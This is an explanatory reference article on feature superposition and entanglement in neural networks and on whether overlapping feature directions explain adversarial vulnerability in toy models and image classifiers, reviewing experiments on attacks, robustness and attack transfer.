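# Feature entanglement and adversarial brittleness in neural networks

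## What are entangled features and adversarial examples?

Features, the properties of an input that a neural network represents, are entangled when one cannot be read or changed without disturbing another. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give a wrong answer, although the right answer has not changed. An early link between the two came from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022), which found that very small networks became easier to fool as they packed more features into the same space. Researchers still disagree about how far that link extends to full-sized networks, partly because they use the same terms for different things.

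### Features as directions

A neural network processes an input, such as an image or a sentence, in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. One can treat a list of d numbers as a vector, a point in a space of d dimensions, and this vector h is the layer's representation of the input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". The usual model gives each feature i a fixed direction vᵢ in the space and a strength aᵢ that varies from input to input. The representation is then a sum:

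h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + … = Σ aᵢvᵢ

For a French sentence about a dog, h is the French direction plus the dog direction, plus the directions for whatever else the sentence contains. Projecting h onto a feature's direction gives the feature's readout, which estimates how strongly that feature is present. If all directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, the readout equals aᵢ exactly. If the directions overlap, the readout also includes a contribution from other features, called interference.

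Elhage and colleagues give two reasons for treating features as directions. First, in word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" leads to "queen". Second, most of a network's computation is linear, so later layers can easily use features represented as directions. They consider three working definitions of a feature without settling on one, but lean towards a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron. Any count of the features in a real network therefore depends on the definition used.

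The idea that features are directions is a hypothesis, called the linear representation hypothesis, and it has exceptions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split it into two claims, that every feature lies along a single line and that a representation is a sum of a few such features. They disputed the first. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week arranged in order around one circle and the months around another. A circle needs two dimensions, and no rotation of the axes splits either circle into two features that are independent or that never occur together. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that these models use them for calendar arithmetic.

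The meaning of the circle is less clear. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between two weekdays represent anything, working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. Small changes near a weekday had little effect on later layers, but changes of the same size in the gaps between weekdays had a large effect. Naming a time of day moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. The weekdays therefore seem to be seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle, rather than points on a continuous scale. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a circle can also arise when a layer compresses several correlated one-dimensional features. These findings don't rule out the linear picture for the many features that behave like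 directions, but it is a working model, and some features do not fit it.

### Superposition and sparsity

A space of d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to each other, and networks often need more. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples that don't depend on any theory of features. The image classifier ResNet-18 distinguishes 1,000 classes from a representation of 512 numbers, and Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) from 4,096 numbers.

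In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of the feature directions must overlap. The definition also requires that a decoder, meaning any rule that computes feature strengths from h, can recover those strengths to a good approximation. Without this requirement, any set of overlapping directions would qualify, even one from which no useful information could be recovered.

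Superposition is practical because features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature is present (1) with probability p and absent (0) otherwise, independently of the other. The layer stores feature 1 as +1 and feature 2 as −1, so h is their difference. The decoder decodes a positive h as feature 1 and a negative h as feature 2.

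| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | h | Decoder's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | neither (correct) |
| present | absent | +1 | feature 1 (correct) |
| absent | present | −1 | feature 2 (correct) |
| present | present | 0 | neither (wrong) |

The decoder errs only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². If each feature is present in one input in 20, that is one input in 400. The expected squared error, summed over both features, is 2p², or 0.005. Giving the whole dimension to feature 1 and always reporting feature 2 as absent would produce an error of p, or 0.05, which is ten times as much. The advantage of sharing shrinks as the features become more common and disappears when p reaches one half.

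The decoder in this example uses a ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero and so removes the trace that one feature leaves in the other's readout. A linear decoder explains at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A feature may therefore be present even if a linear test fails to find it.

Networks do learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a set of artificial features and then reconstruct them. With five features that were usually present and only two dimensions, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. As the researchers made the features sparser, such networks stored more of them, at first in opposed pairs like the one in the table. A version without the ReLU stored no additional features at any level of sparsity.

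### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

A neuron is one coordinate of the representation, or one number in the list. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated features. Polysemantic neurons can result from superposition or from other causes, though people often take them as a sign of superposition. For example, suppose a layer has one neuron for "French" and one for "dog". If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. This happens without superposition, since the two directions are still at right angles and each feature can still be read out exactly.

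Polysemantic neurons can also appear by accident in a layer with spare dimensions. Shi and colleagues review models in which the random initial weights happen to assign several features to the same neuron and training does not separate them. Establishing superposition therefore requires checking whether the feature directions overlap and whether they can be recovered. The older term "distributed representation" does not identify superposition either, since Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* (2023) argues that it covers two different ideas, composition and superposition, which compete with each other.

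In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance. Researchers commonly estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained on the activations of the network being studied. The SAE converts h into a much longer list of coefficients, nearly all zero, and rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions weighted by those coefficients. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the number or size of nonzero coefficients. Each coefficient, together with its direction, is called a latent.

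A latent is only a candidate feature until researchers show that it corresponds to one. The experimenter chooses how many latents there are, so that number is little evidence of how many features the network has. In a dictionary of 34 million latents for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 12 million were ever active. More worryingly, Shi and colleagues cite a test in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Findings that rest on SAEs therefore need other support, ideally an intervention that changes the network's behaviour in the predicted way.

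### Three kinds of entanglement

Overlap is the kind of entanglement that superposition produces. Two features overlap when their directions are not at right angles, so a change along one direction also changes the readout of the other. Once the directions are known, one can measure overlap as the angle between them.

Features are nested when the meaning of one implies the other. Every dog is an animal, so the "animal" feature is present whenever the "dog" feature is, even if their directions are perpendicular. A method that learns features from data may then use a single "dog" latent to represent both, leaving the general "animal" latent inactive on inputs that contain dogs.

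Scattering means that a network holds several partial copies of one concept where a single copy would do. Kumar, Clune and colleagues call this a fractured representation in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). In their example, a network has one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics, so improving one does not improve the other. They reserve "entangled" for a related problem, where behaviours that should be independent affect each other, as when the neurons that change hair colour in a picture also change the foliage behind it.

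Their evidence comes from pairs of networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search with no fixed target. The other learned to reproduce the finished image by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains nearly all modern networks. The evolved network built the image from reusable parts, while the trained one showed little such order. Each network generates only a single image, so extending the finding to large models is a conjecture, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge.

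Other papers use "entanglement" to mean the mixing of classes. In *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019) call a representation entangled if inputs from different classes lie about as close together as inputs from the same class. When they rewarded this mixing in the hidden layers of an image classifier, average accuracy on handwritten digits rose slightly, from 98.82% to 99.16%.

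### Adversarial examples

To make "altered slightly" precise, researchers set a limit ε on the size of the change, usually measured in one of two ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limits are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Under the L-infinity limit, an attacker can shift every one of the 3,072 values in an image by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. Under the L2 limit, an attacker can move a single value by half its range and leave the rest unchanged, or move every value by slightly more than two steps. Researchers who use either limit assume that such a small change never alters what the picture shows.

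The standard way to find a damaging change is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how the network's loss, its measure of error, responds to each input value. The attacker then moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the loss, pulls the result back inside the limit if it has strayed outside, and repeats:

x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓL))

Here α is the step size, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and Π pulls the result back into the allowed region. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

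Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The measured value is only an upper bound on the network's true robustness, because a stronger, untried attack might exist. Tests have become stricter for this reason. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still reports results against PGD with 20 and 100 steps, but adds AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that researchers consider more reliable.

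Adversarial training is the main defence. At each step, it attacks the current network, usually with PGD, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues framed this as two nested optimisations: the inner one finds the permitted change to each input that most increases the loss, and the outer one finds the weights that minimise the average of those losses. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. The defence is incomplete, and it also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The most robust of 98 models that Bunzel (2026) compared in *VanillaBench* reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the 8/255 limit and 93.6% on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% on unaltered images for the best ordinary classifier.

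### Two ways to fail

The assumption that a small change to an input preserves its correct label can fail. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, changed 20 pixels in an image of a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5. Some classifiers still labeled it a 3, which robust accuracy would count as correct.

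Researchers distinguish two kinds of adversarial example. In a sensitivity-based example, a change to the input alters the network's answer but not the correct label. In an invariance-based one, the network gives the same answer even though the correct label has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) named this second failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. Overlap between feature directions is a proposed cause of excessive sensitivity. The training objective is a suspected cause of excessive invariance, because it rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using every relevant property of the input.

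## How can overlapping features let a small change flip a prediction?

When two feature directions overlap, the strength of each feature affects the readout of the other. One such effect is usually too small to matter, but an attacker can change many features slightly at once, choosing each change so that it pushes the same readout in the same direction. The combined effect can be large enough to produce a wrong answer. Several groups have tested this mechanism in small networks whose features they know exactly.

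### The interference formula

Take a representation h = Σ aᵢvᵢ in which every direction vᵢ has length one. The readout of feature j is the dot product vⱼ·h: multiply the two vectors number by number and add the results. Since h is a sum, the readout is a sum too:

vⱼ·h = Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

One term belongs to feature j itself. It equals aⱼ(vⱼ·vⱼ), which is simply aⱼ, because a vector of length one has a dot product of 1 with itself. Writing that term separately gives

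vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

where the sum now runs over every feature i other than j. The first part is the correct value and the second is the interference. The overlap vⱼ·vᵢ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 0 at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. Interference can be large because one strong feature overlaps heavily with feature j, or because many weak ones overlap with it slightly and their contributions have the same sign.

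Elhage and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole network. Their small networks compress a list x of feature strengths to h = Wx and reconstruct it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions and b is a list of biases. Each entry of WᵀW is the overlap between two features. Without superposition, the row for the first feature is (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so its output depends on no other feature. With superposition, the row looks more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), with ε small. These small entries are side effects of the compression, and an attacker can use every one of them to change the first feature's output. More training data would not remove them, because the network that best fits unlimited sparse data still stores extra features in superposition.

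### Why ordinary inputs hide the interference

Training minimises the average error, and when features are rare, few of the inputs in that average have bad interference. Suppose there are 100 independent features and each is present in one input in 1,000. About 95% of the inputs that contain any feature then contain exactly one. Elhage and colleagues split the training loss by the number of active features and found that, as features become rarer, inputs with a single active feature dominate the part of the loss that depends on how the directions are arranged.

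On such an input, the readout of each absent feature is the present feature's strength times the overlap between the two. The ReLU removes the result if the overlap is negative, as in the earlier two-feature example. If the overlap is slightly positive, a negative bias can push the result below zero so that the ReLU removes it too. The bias also lowers the readouts of features that are present. In the trained networks, the features' direction vectors are longer, which compensates for this.

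Training also affects which features overlap. In the same toy networks, features that tended to occur together ended up at right angles when there was room, while features that never occurred together shared dimensions, pointing in opposite directions where possible. The worst interference therefore comes from combinations that the training data rarely or never contain, but that an attacker can supply.

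*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) examines how many features can be active at once before ReLU(WᵀWx + b) stops identifying correctly which ones are present. If the active features are chosen at random from n features in d dimensions, recovery works with high probability for up to roughly d/log n active features. If an adversary chooses them, the guarantee covers only about √d, even when the feature directions are as well spread as possible. For 128,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, these limits are about 350 and 64, ignoring the constants in both results. The theorems treat each feature as fully on or fully off, so they cover an adversary who chooses which features appear but not one who changes the strengths of many features slightly.

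### How small changes add up

The following example, calculated for this reference and not taken from an experiment, shows the size of the effect for slight changes. It uses 100 feature directions of length one, spread evenly through 20 dimensions. Here, "spread evenly" means that the directions form a tight frame, so for any vector of length one, the squares of its dot products with all 100 directions add up to 100/20 = 5.

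For one target feature, this means the squared overlaps of its direction add up to 5, including 1 for its overlap with itself. The other 99 directions share the remaining 4, an average of about 0.04 each, so a typical overlap is about 0.2, the square root of 0.04. If one other feature is active at strength 1, it shifts the target's readout by about 0.2 up or down. A bias of −0.3 would hide that shift completely.

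Suppose an attacker changes the strengths of the other 99 features by small amounts δᵢ and leaves the target feature alone. The target's readout shifts by Σ δᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), which is the dot product of the list of changes with the list of overlaps. If the changes have a fixed L2 size e, the shift is largest when the two lists are proportional, and it then equals the product of their L2 sizes. The list of overlaps has L2 size √4 = 2, so the largest possible shift is 2e. To achieve it, the attacker raises the features that overlap positively with the target and lowers the ones that overlap negatively. If the attacker may change the target as well, the L2 size of the overlaps becomes √5 and the largest shift is about 2.24e.

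With e = 0.25, each of the 99 features moves by only about 0.025, but the target's readout moves by 0.5. That is enough to overcome the bias of −0.3, so the network detects a feature that is absent. The table compares this attack with other changes of the same L2 size.

| Change to the feature strengths (L2 size 0.25) | Shift in the target's readout |
|---|---|
| Random change to the other 99 features | typically about 0.05 |
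| Best change to the other 99 that only raises strengths | about 0.35 |
| Best change to the other 99 | 0.50 |
| Best change to all 100 | 0.56 |
| Best change to all 100 if no directions overlapped | 0.25 |

The second row assumes that positive and negative overlaps contribute equally. The best attack on the other 99 features is about ten times as effective as random noise of the same size, because the attacker's contributions all have the same sign, while random contributions mostly cancel.

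The equal overlap of 0.2 is a simplification. Djaljapayan, Liao and Yu (2026), in *Real equiangular lines in dimensions 18–20 and sharp fixed-angle bounds*, proved that at most 90 lines in 20 dimensions can all meet at the same angle, so 100 directions cannot all have overlaps of the same size, and some must be larger than 0.2 and others smaller. This does not change the maximum shifts of 2e and 2.24e, which depend only on the sum of the squared overlaps. Trained networks also need not spread their features evenly. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that typical overlaps in a heavily superposed toy model scale as one over the square root of the width, which would be 0.22 for 20 dimensions. According to the same paper, equal angles are not the best arrangement when some features are more frequent than others, since important features benefit from smaller overlaps.

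A more serious limitation is that e measures a change in feature strengths, while an attacker on a real image classifier changes pixels. The formula does not give the number of pixels that must change to move a feature by 0.025. The amplification from overlap alone can also be modest. If the 1,000 class directions of ResNet-18 were evenly spread through its 512 dimensions, overlap would amplify the best attack on one class's readout by a factor of √(1000/512), or about 1.4. For overlap to explain why tiny pixel changes fool such a network, much of the amplification would have to happen in earlier layers. Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that interference at one layer produces false feature activations, which the next layer takes as input, and that the attacker can exploit overlap again there. Toy networks with a single compressed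 layer cannot be used to test this.

### Vulnerability rises with superposition in toy networks

In the first experiment of this kind, Elhage and colleagues changed x by up to a tenth of the average input's L2 norm and measured the harm to the reconstruction. They first searched for attacks with gradient descent, which did poorly on very sparse inputs. On those inputs the ReLU units output zero 99% of the time, and a unit stuck at zero provides no gradient. Researchers call this problem gradient masking. The network is still vulnerable, but gradient-based attacks fail to find the weakness. The team therefore calculated the best attack on each output directly, as a change proportional to that feature's row of WᵀW, and used the most damaging one.

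Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The worked example suggests why, since in an evenly spread arrangement the square of the largest possible shift in a readout is e² times the number of features per dimension. The match is only approximate because the experiment measured error over all outputs and after the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to apply the result to real networks, because other explanations of adversarial examples don't involve superposition.

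Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 100 features and 20 hidden units, as in the worked example. They trained 30 networks and varied how often features appeared, from every input to one input in ten. Rarer features lead to more superposition, so this indirectly controlled overlap. The main attack added a little random noise, to avoid the flat part of the ReLU, and then took one gradient step, again limited to a tenth of the average input size. They switched to this attack because the earlier one maximises the change to a single output, which may not maximise the total error.

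Vulnerability again increased with superposition, except for a temporary drop when the networks arranged their features in antipodal (opposed) pairs. The linear formula does not predict this drop, since at two features per dimension it gives a factor of √2, between 1 for no superposition and √5 for all 100 features. One possible reason for the drop is that a feature in an antipodal pair has only one partner that can interfere with it, and the ReLU removes that partner's negative interference whenever the feature is absent. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the drop, but conjecture that robustness depends on the pattern of overlaps as well as their total amount. Their comparison of individual inputs fits the general mechanism. In ordinarily trained networks, clean inputs activated a few features with little interference between them, while attacked inputs activated many interfering features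 at once.

When Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. That figure applies only to this attack, and Shi and colleagues add that it relies on a proxy, because features per dimension is calculated from the lengths of the direction vectors rather than by testing which features a decoder can recover. Changing how often features appear also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the correlation, since sparser inputs leave fewer ReLU units active for a gradient attack to exploit. The argument is reasonable, but the experiment still changes the data and the overlap together.

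### A classification task with a known answer

A model that only reconstructs a list of features has no class prediction to flip. Stevinson and colleagues therefore built a classification task in which they could calculate the correct answer after any change to the input.

Each input is a list of numbers divided into blocks, one per class, and each number is evidence for its block's class. In the basic version, each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The network compresses the input x to a short vector h = Wₑx and then computes a score for each class c as w_c·h, where w_c is the direction used to read out evidence for that class. Because h has fewer dimensions than there are classes, the class directions must overlap. Training brought accuracy above 95%. An attack counts as successful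 only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one, so there is no need to assume that a small change preserves the label.

Suppose the attacker wants to move the prediction from class j to class k. The quantity to increase is the score of class k minus that of class j, which is (w_k − w_j)·h. A change δ to the input changes h by Wₑδ, and so changes the difference in scores by

(w_k − w_j)·Wₑδ = [Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)]·δ

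The vector in square brackets does not depend on δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors of fixed length is largest when they point the same way. The best change of a given L2 size is therefore proportional to Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j).

In this formula, each piece of evidence changes in proportion to the overlap between its direction and w_k − w_j. If all class directions were at right angles, only the evidence for classes j and k would change, so the attacker would have to weaken the real evidence for j or strengthen the real evidence for k. When directions overlap, the attacker can also use evidence for unrelated classes.

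Stevinson and colleagues describe an arrangement of three classes in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2. Suppose each class has one piece of evidence, and the network writes and reads each class along its own direction. The scores below follow from this setup and show how the prediction flips.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the attack | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
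| Score before the attack | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Score after the attack | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

Adding 0.1 to the evidence for class 3 raises the score of class 1 and lowers the score of class 2. This flips the prediction from 2 to 1, even though class 2 has the most evidence both before and after the change. If the third direction were (1, 1)/√2 instead, evidence for class 3 would add equally to the scores of classes 1 and 2 and could not change their order. Both arrangements squeeze three classes into two dimensions, so which attack works depends on the angles between the directions as well as the amount of compression.

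To test the formula, Stevinson and colleagues ran PGD attacks with an L2 limit of 0.2 on networks of three sizes, with five random starts for each. They measured the cosine similarity between each successful attack and the predicted one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions scored about zero. Adding a ReLU and biases to the output did not change the results for the two larger sizes. Attacks that do not use exact gradients matched the prediction less closely. With a limit of 0.1 on the largest network, a method that estimates the gradient from small trial changes scored 0.79, and a random search called Square Attack scored 0.55.

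The close match with PGD is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem. In a linear network, Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j) is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, whether or not any directions overlap. PGD follows gradients, so it should find a similar direction either way. Shi and colleagues similarly object that the attack formula alone does not establish that superposition is the source of the vulnerability. The experiments that remove or vary the overlap are stronger evidence.

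### What the controls change besides overlap

In one of these experiments, Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many hidden dimensions as there were classes. The network learned class directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any size tested. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

Widening the network removes the overlap, but it also adds parameters and ends the loss of information. A linear network with at least two fewer dimensions than classes, as in the three sizes above, must send some combinations of evidence with different correct answers to the same h, so no decoder can get all of them right. Overlap without that loss can be harmless. For example, three class directions set 120 degrees apart in a plane overlap, but they lose only an amount added equally to every class total, which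 never changes which total is largest. With one dimension per class, the network can keep every class total and compute the correct rule exactly, and it would then make no errors, adversarial or ordinary. The result shows that this task has no adversarial examples once the compression is gone, but it cannot separate the effect of overlap from that of lost information.

A second experiment varied the number of classes at two fixed widths. The table gives robust accuracy at an L2 limit of 0.2.

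| Width of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 hidden dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy falls steadily along each row, as the overlap account predicts. But within a row, the network's width is fixed, so the number of classes grows along with the overlap, and more classes give an attacker more ways to cause an error. Comparing the two rows helps to separate these effects. Robust accuracy was 31.0% with six classes in two dimensions and 92.0% with five classes in five dimensions, so the number of classes cannot explain most of the difference. However, these networks also differ in width, which clearly has its own effect, because the wider network was more robust at the same ratio when there were two or more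 classes per dimension. With one class per dimension, robust accuracy is below 100% even though no attack succeeded in the earlier test. This is probably because robust accuracy compares the network's answer with the original label, and some permitted changes alter the correct answer.

Stevinson and colleagues also held the width and number of classes fixed while forcing one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes did not change the evidence for that class. This matches the formula and shows that overlap determines which inputs an attack uses, but it does not measure how much harder the network became to fool. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Within their task, the claim that it is sufficient is well supported, as long as "superposition" includes the loss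 of information that comes with heavy compression.

### Why attacks transfer between networks

An attack designed for one network often fools another trained separately. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might explain this, if correlations in the data lead different networks to arrange their features in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea by changing which pieces of evidence tended to appear together in their classification task.

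In one dataset, all the evidence was independent. In another, each piece of evidence for one class always appeared with a particular piece of evidence for a second class. In the last, the classes formed a ring, and neighbouring classes were often active at the same time. Networks tend to keep features that occur together from interfering, so stronger correlations leave fewer good ways to arrange the features. For each dataset, the team trained ten networks from different random starts, giving 45 pairs. They compared the two networks' class-to-class overlaps in each pair, then tried attacks made for one network on the other.

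| Correlations in the training data | Similarity of class overlaps (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Partner classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Ring of classes | 0.92 | 98% |

Without correlations, two networks can both exceed 95% accuracy and still share almost no attacks. Their class directions are at different angles, so a change that helps an attacker in one network may hinder them in the other. With the ring, all the networks learn nearly the same arrangement apart from a rotation or reflection, and nearly all attacks carry over. The effect on geometry was somewhat weaker in larger networks, where the ring gave a similarity of 0.80 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

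A short proof accompanies the experiment. Suppose that all the directions in a second network are those of the first, rotated by an orthogonal matrix Q, so that QᵀQ is the identity. The best attack on the second network is then

(QWₑ)ᵀ(Qw_k − Qw_j) = WₑᵀQᵀQ(w_k − w_j) = Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

which is also the best attack on the first. The proof is correct, but it says little about superposition in particular. Rotating every direction leaves every class score unchanged, so the two networks give identical answers to every possible input. Any attack on one must work on the other, overlap or no overlap.

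Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proved a more general version, in which the two representations may differ by any invertible linear map, even one that changes the angles between features. Attacks on the input still transfer perfectly because the networks compute the same function, but attacks that alter the representation directly generally do not. The researchers also trained ten ResNet-18 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Changes to the images transferred well between these networks, while changes to the internal activations mostly failed on the other networks. For an ordinary attack to transfer, two networks therefore need to respond similarly to the attacked input, and having similar angles between features is only one way for that to happen.

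The two accounts agree in the classification task of Stevinson and colleagues. The networks there are linear, so the overlaps between the directions that write evidence and the directions that read it fully determine how inputs map to scores. Networks with similar overlaps therefore give similar scores, even on the unusual combinations of evidence that attackers use. Training makes the networks' scores similar on ordinary inputs, but they can still differ on other inputs unless correlations in the data also determine the angles between the directions. Without correlations, the attack transfer rate was 5%, which shows that networks can differ widely on those other inputs while performing the task about equally well.

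## Does overlap explain attacks on trained networks, or are the features themselves brittle?

In a toy network, researchers know every feature and can calculate the right answer after any change, but they can do neither in a trained image classifier. They can still easily inspect the directions in its final layer, which has one per class, because the weights give them exactly. Stevinson and colleagues used these directions to test whether overlap shapes attacks on real images. Their account competes with an older one, in which classifiers learn patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse.

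### Attacks on classifiers with a narrow last layer

Stevinson and colleagues mainly trained vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and process the patches together. They inserted a linear bottleneck layer just before the final layer to compress the representation to m numbers. As in the toy task, the final layer computes each class score as w_c·h. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and m = 2, all ten class directions lie in one plane, and the average size of their overlaps was 0.61. With m = 10, the directions can all be at right angles to each other, and the average fell to 0.12.

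For every successful attack δ, which moved the prediction from a source class s to a target class t, the team compared two lists with one entry per class:

- The input profile gives the effect of the pixel change on each class score. Its entry for class c is g_c·δ, where g_c is the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels.
- The overlap profile comes from the weights alone. Its entry for class c is w_c·(w_t − w_s), the change in that class's score if h moved straight along the direction that favours t over s.

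The comparison excludes the source and target classes, which leaves eight classes on CIFAR-10. An attack succeeds by raising the target's score relative to the source's, and the overlap profile is positive for the target and negative for the source by construction. Including these two classes would therefore inflate the correlation even if overlap had no influence on the others. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the pixel change also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted.

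The table shows the average correlation between the two profiles for attacks that change each pixel value by at most 2/255. The columns show the bottleneck's width as a fraction of the number of classes.

| Dataset | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 (10 classes) | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
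| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

On CIFAR-10 the correlation falls from 0.89 at width 2 to 0.16 at width 10, and on CIFAR-100 it falls from 0.61 at width 20 to 0.34 at width 100. The narrowest CIFAR-10 transformers classified only about 59% of clean images correctly, but their low accuracy does not explain the trend, because ResNet-50 networks with the same bottlenecks kept at least 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and their correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33.

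Most classifiers have no such bottleneck, so Stevinson and colleagues also trained transformers without one and varied the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Strong weight decay makes a network use fewer of its available dimensions, so even a wide layer can behave like a bottleneck. They estimated the effective dimension as the number of principal components, the directions of greatest variation, needed to cover 95% of the variance in the representation. As it fell from 29 to 6, out of 384 available dimensions, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The sharpest rise, from 0.40 to 0.68, came between 10 and 9 effective dimensions, which is about where ten class directions can no longer all be at right angles to each other.

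### What the correlation says about cause

A small pixel change δ moves the representation by roughly u = Jδ, where J holds the derivatives of h with respect to the pixels. The input profile's entry for class c is then w_c·u, and the overlap profile's entry is w_c·(w_t − w_s). Because both profiles use the same class directions, they correlate whenever u points roughly along w_t − w_s. As in the toy task, an attack that follows gradients tends to move the representation in that direction whatever made the network vulnerable.

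Width also affects the correlation by itself. Suppose ten class directions are spread evenly around a circle, and u is a random direction in the plane that raises the target's score relative to the source's. The correlation over all ten classes is then the cosine of the angle between u and w_t − w_s, which averages 2/π, or about 0.64. In ten dimensions with class directions at right angles, the overlap profile is zero for every class except the source and target, so the other classes provide nothing to correlate with. The measured 0.89 is clearly above 0.64, but much of the fall from 0.89 to 0.16 would occur for almost any successful attack.

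The more direct question is whether overlap makes a network easier to fool. Stevinson and colleagues report the accuracy of CIFAR-10 transformers under attack at each width. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of correctly classified images that survived an attack of at most 2/255.

| Width | Average overlap | Profile correlation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share surviving |
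|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |

As the bottleneck widens, average overlap falls to a fifth of its starting value, but accuracy under attack barely changes. Stevinson and colleagues use this result to argue that narrow networks are not fragile simply because they have less capacity. They point out that accuracy on images with ordinary damage, such as blur and noise, rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, while adversarial accuracy did not rise with it. This is a fair argument, but the nearly constant adversarial accuracy is also evidence against the idea that overlap between class directions controls how easily these networks are fooled.

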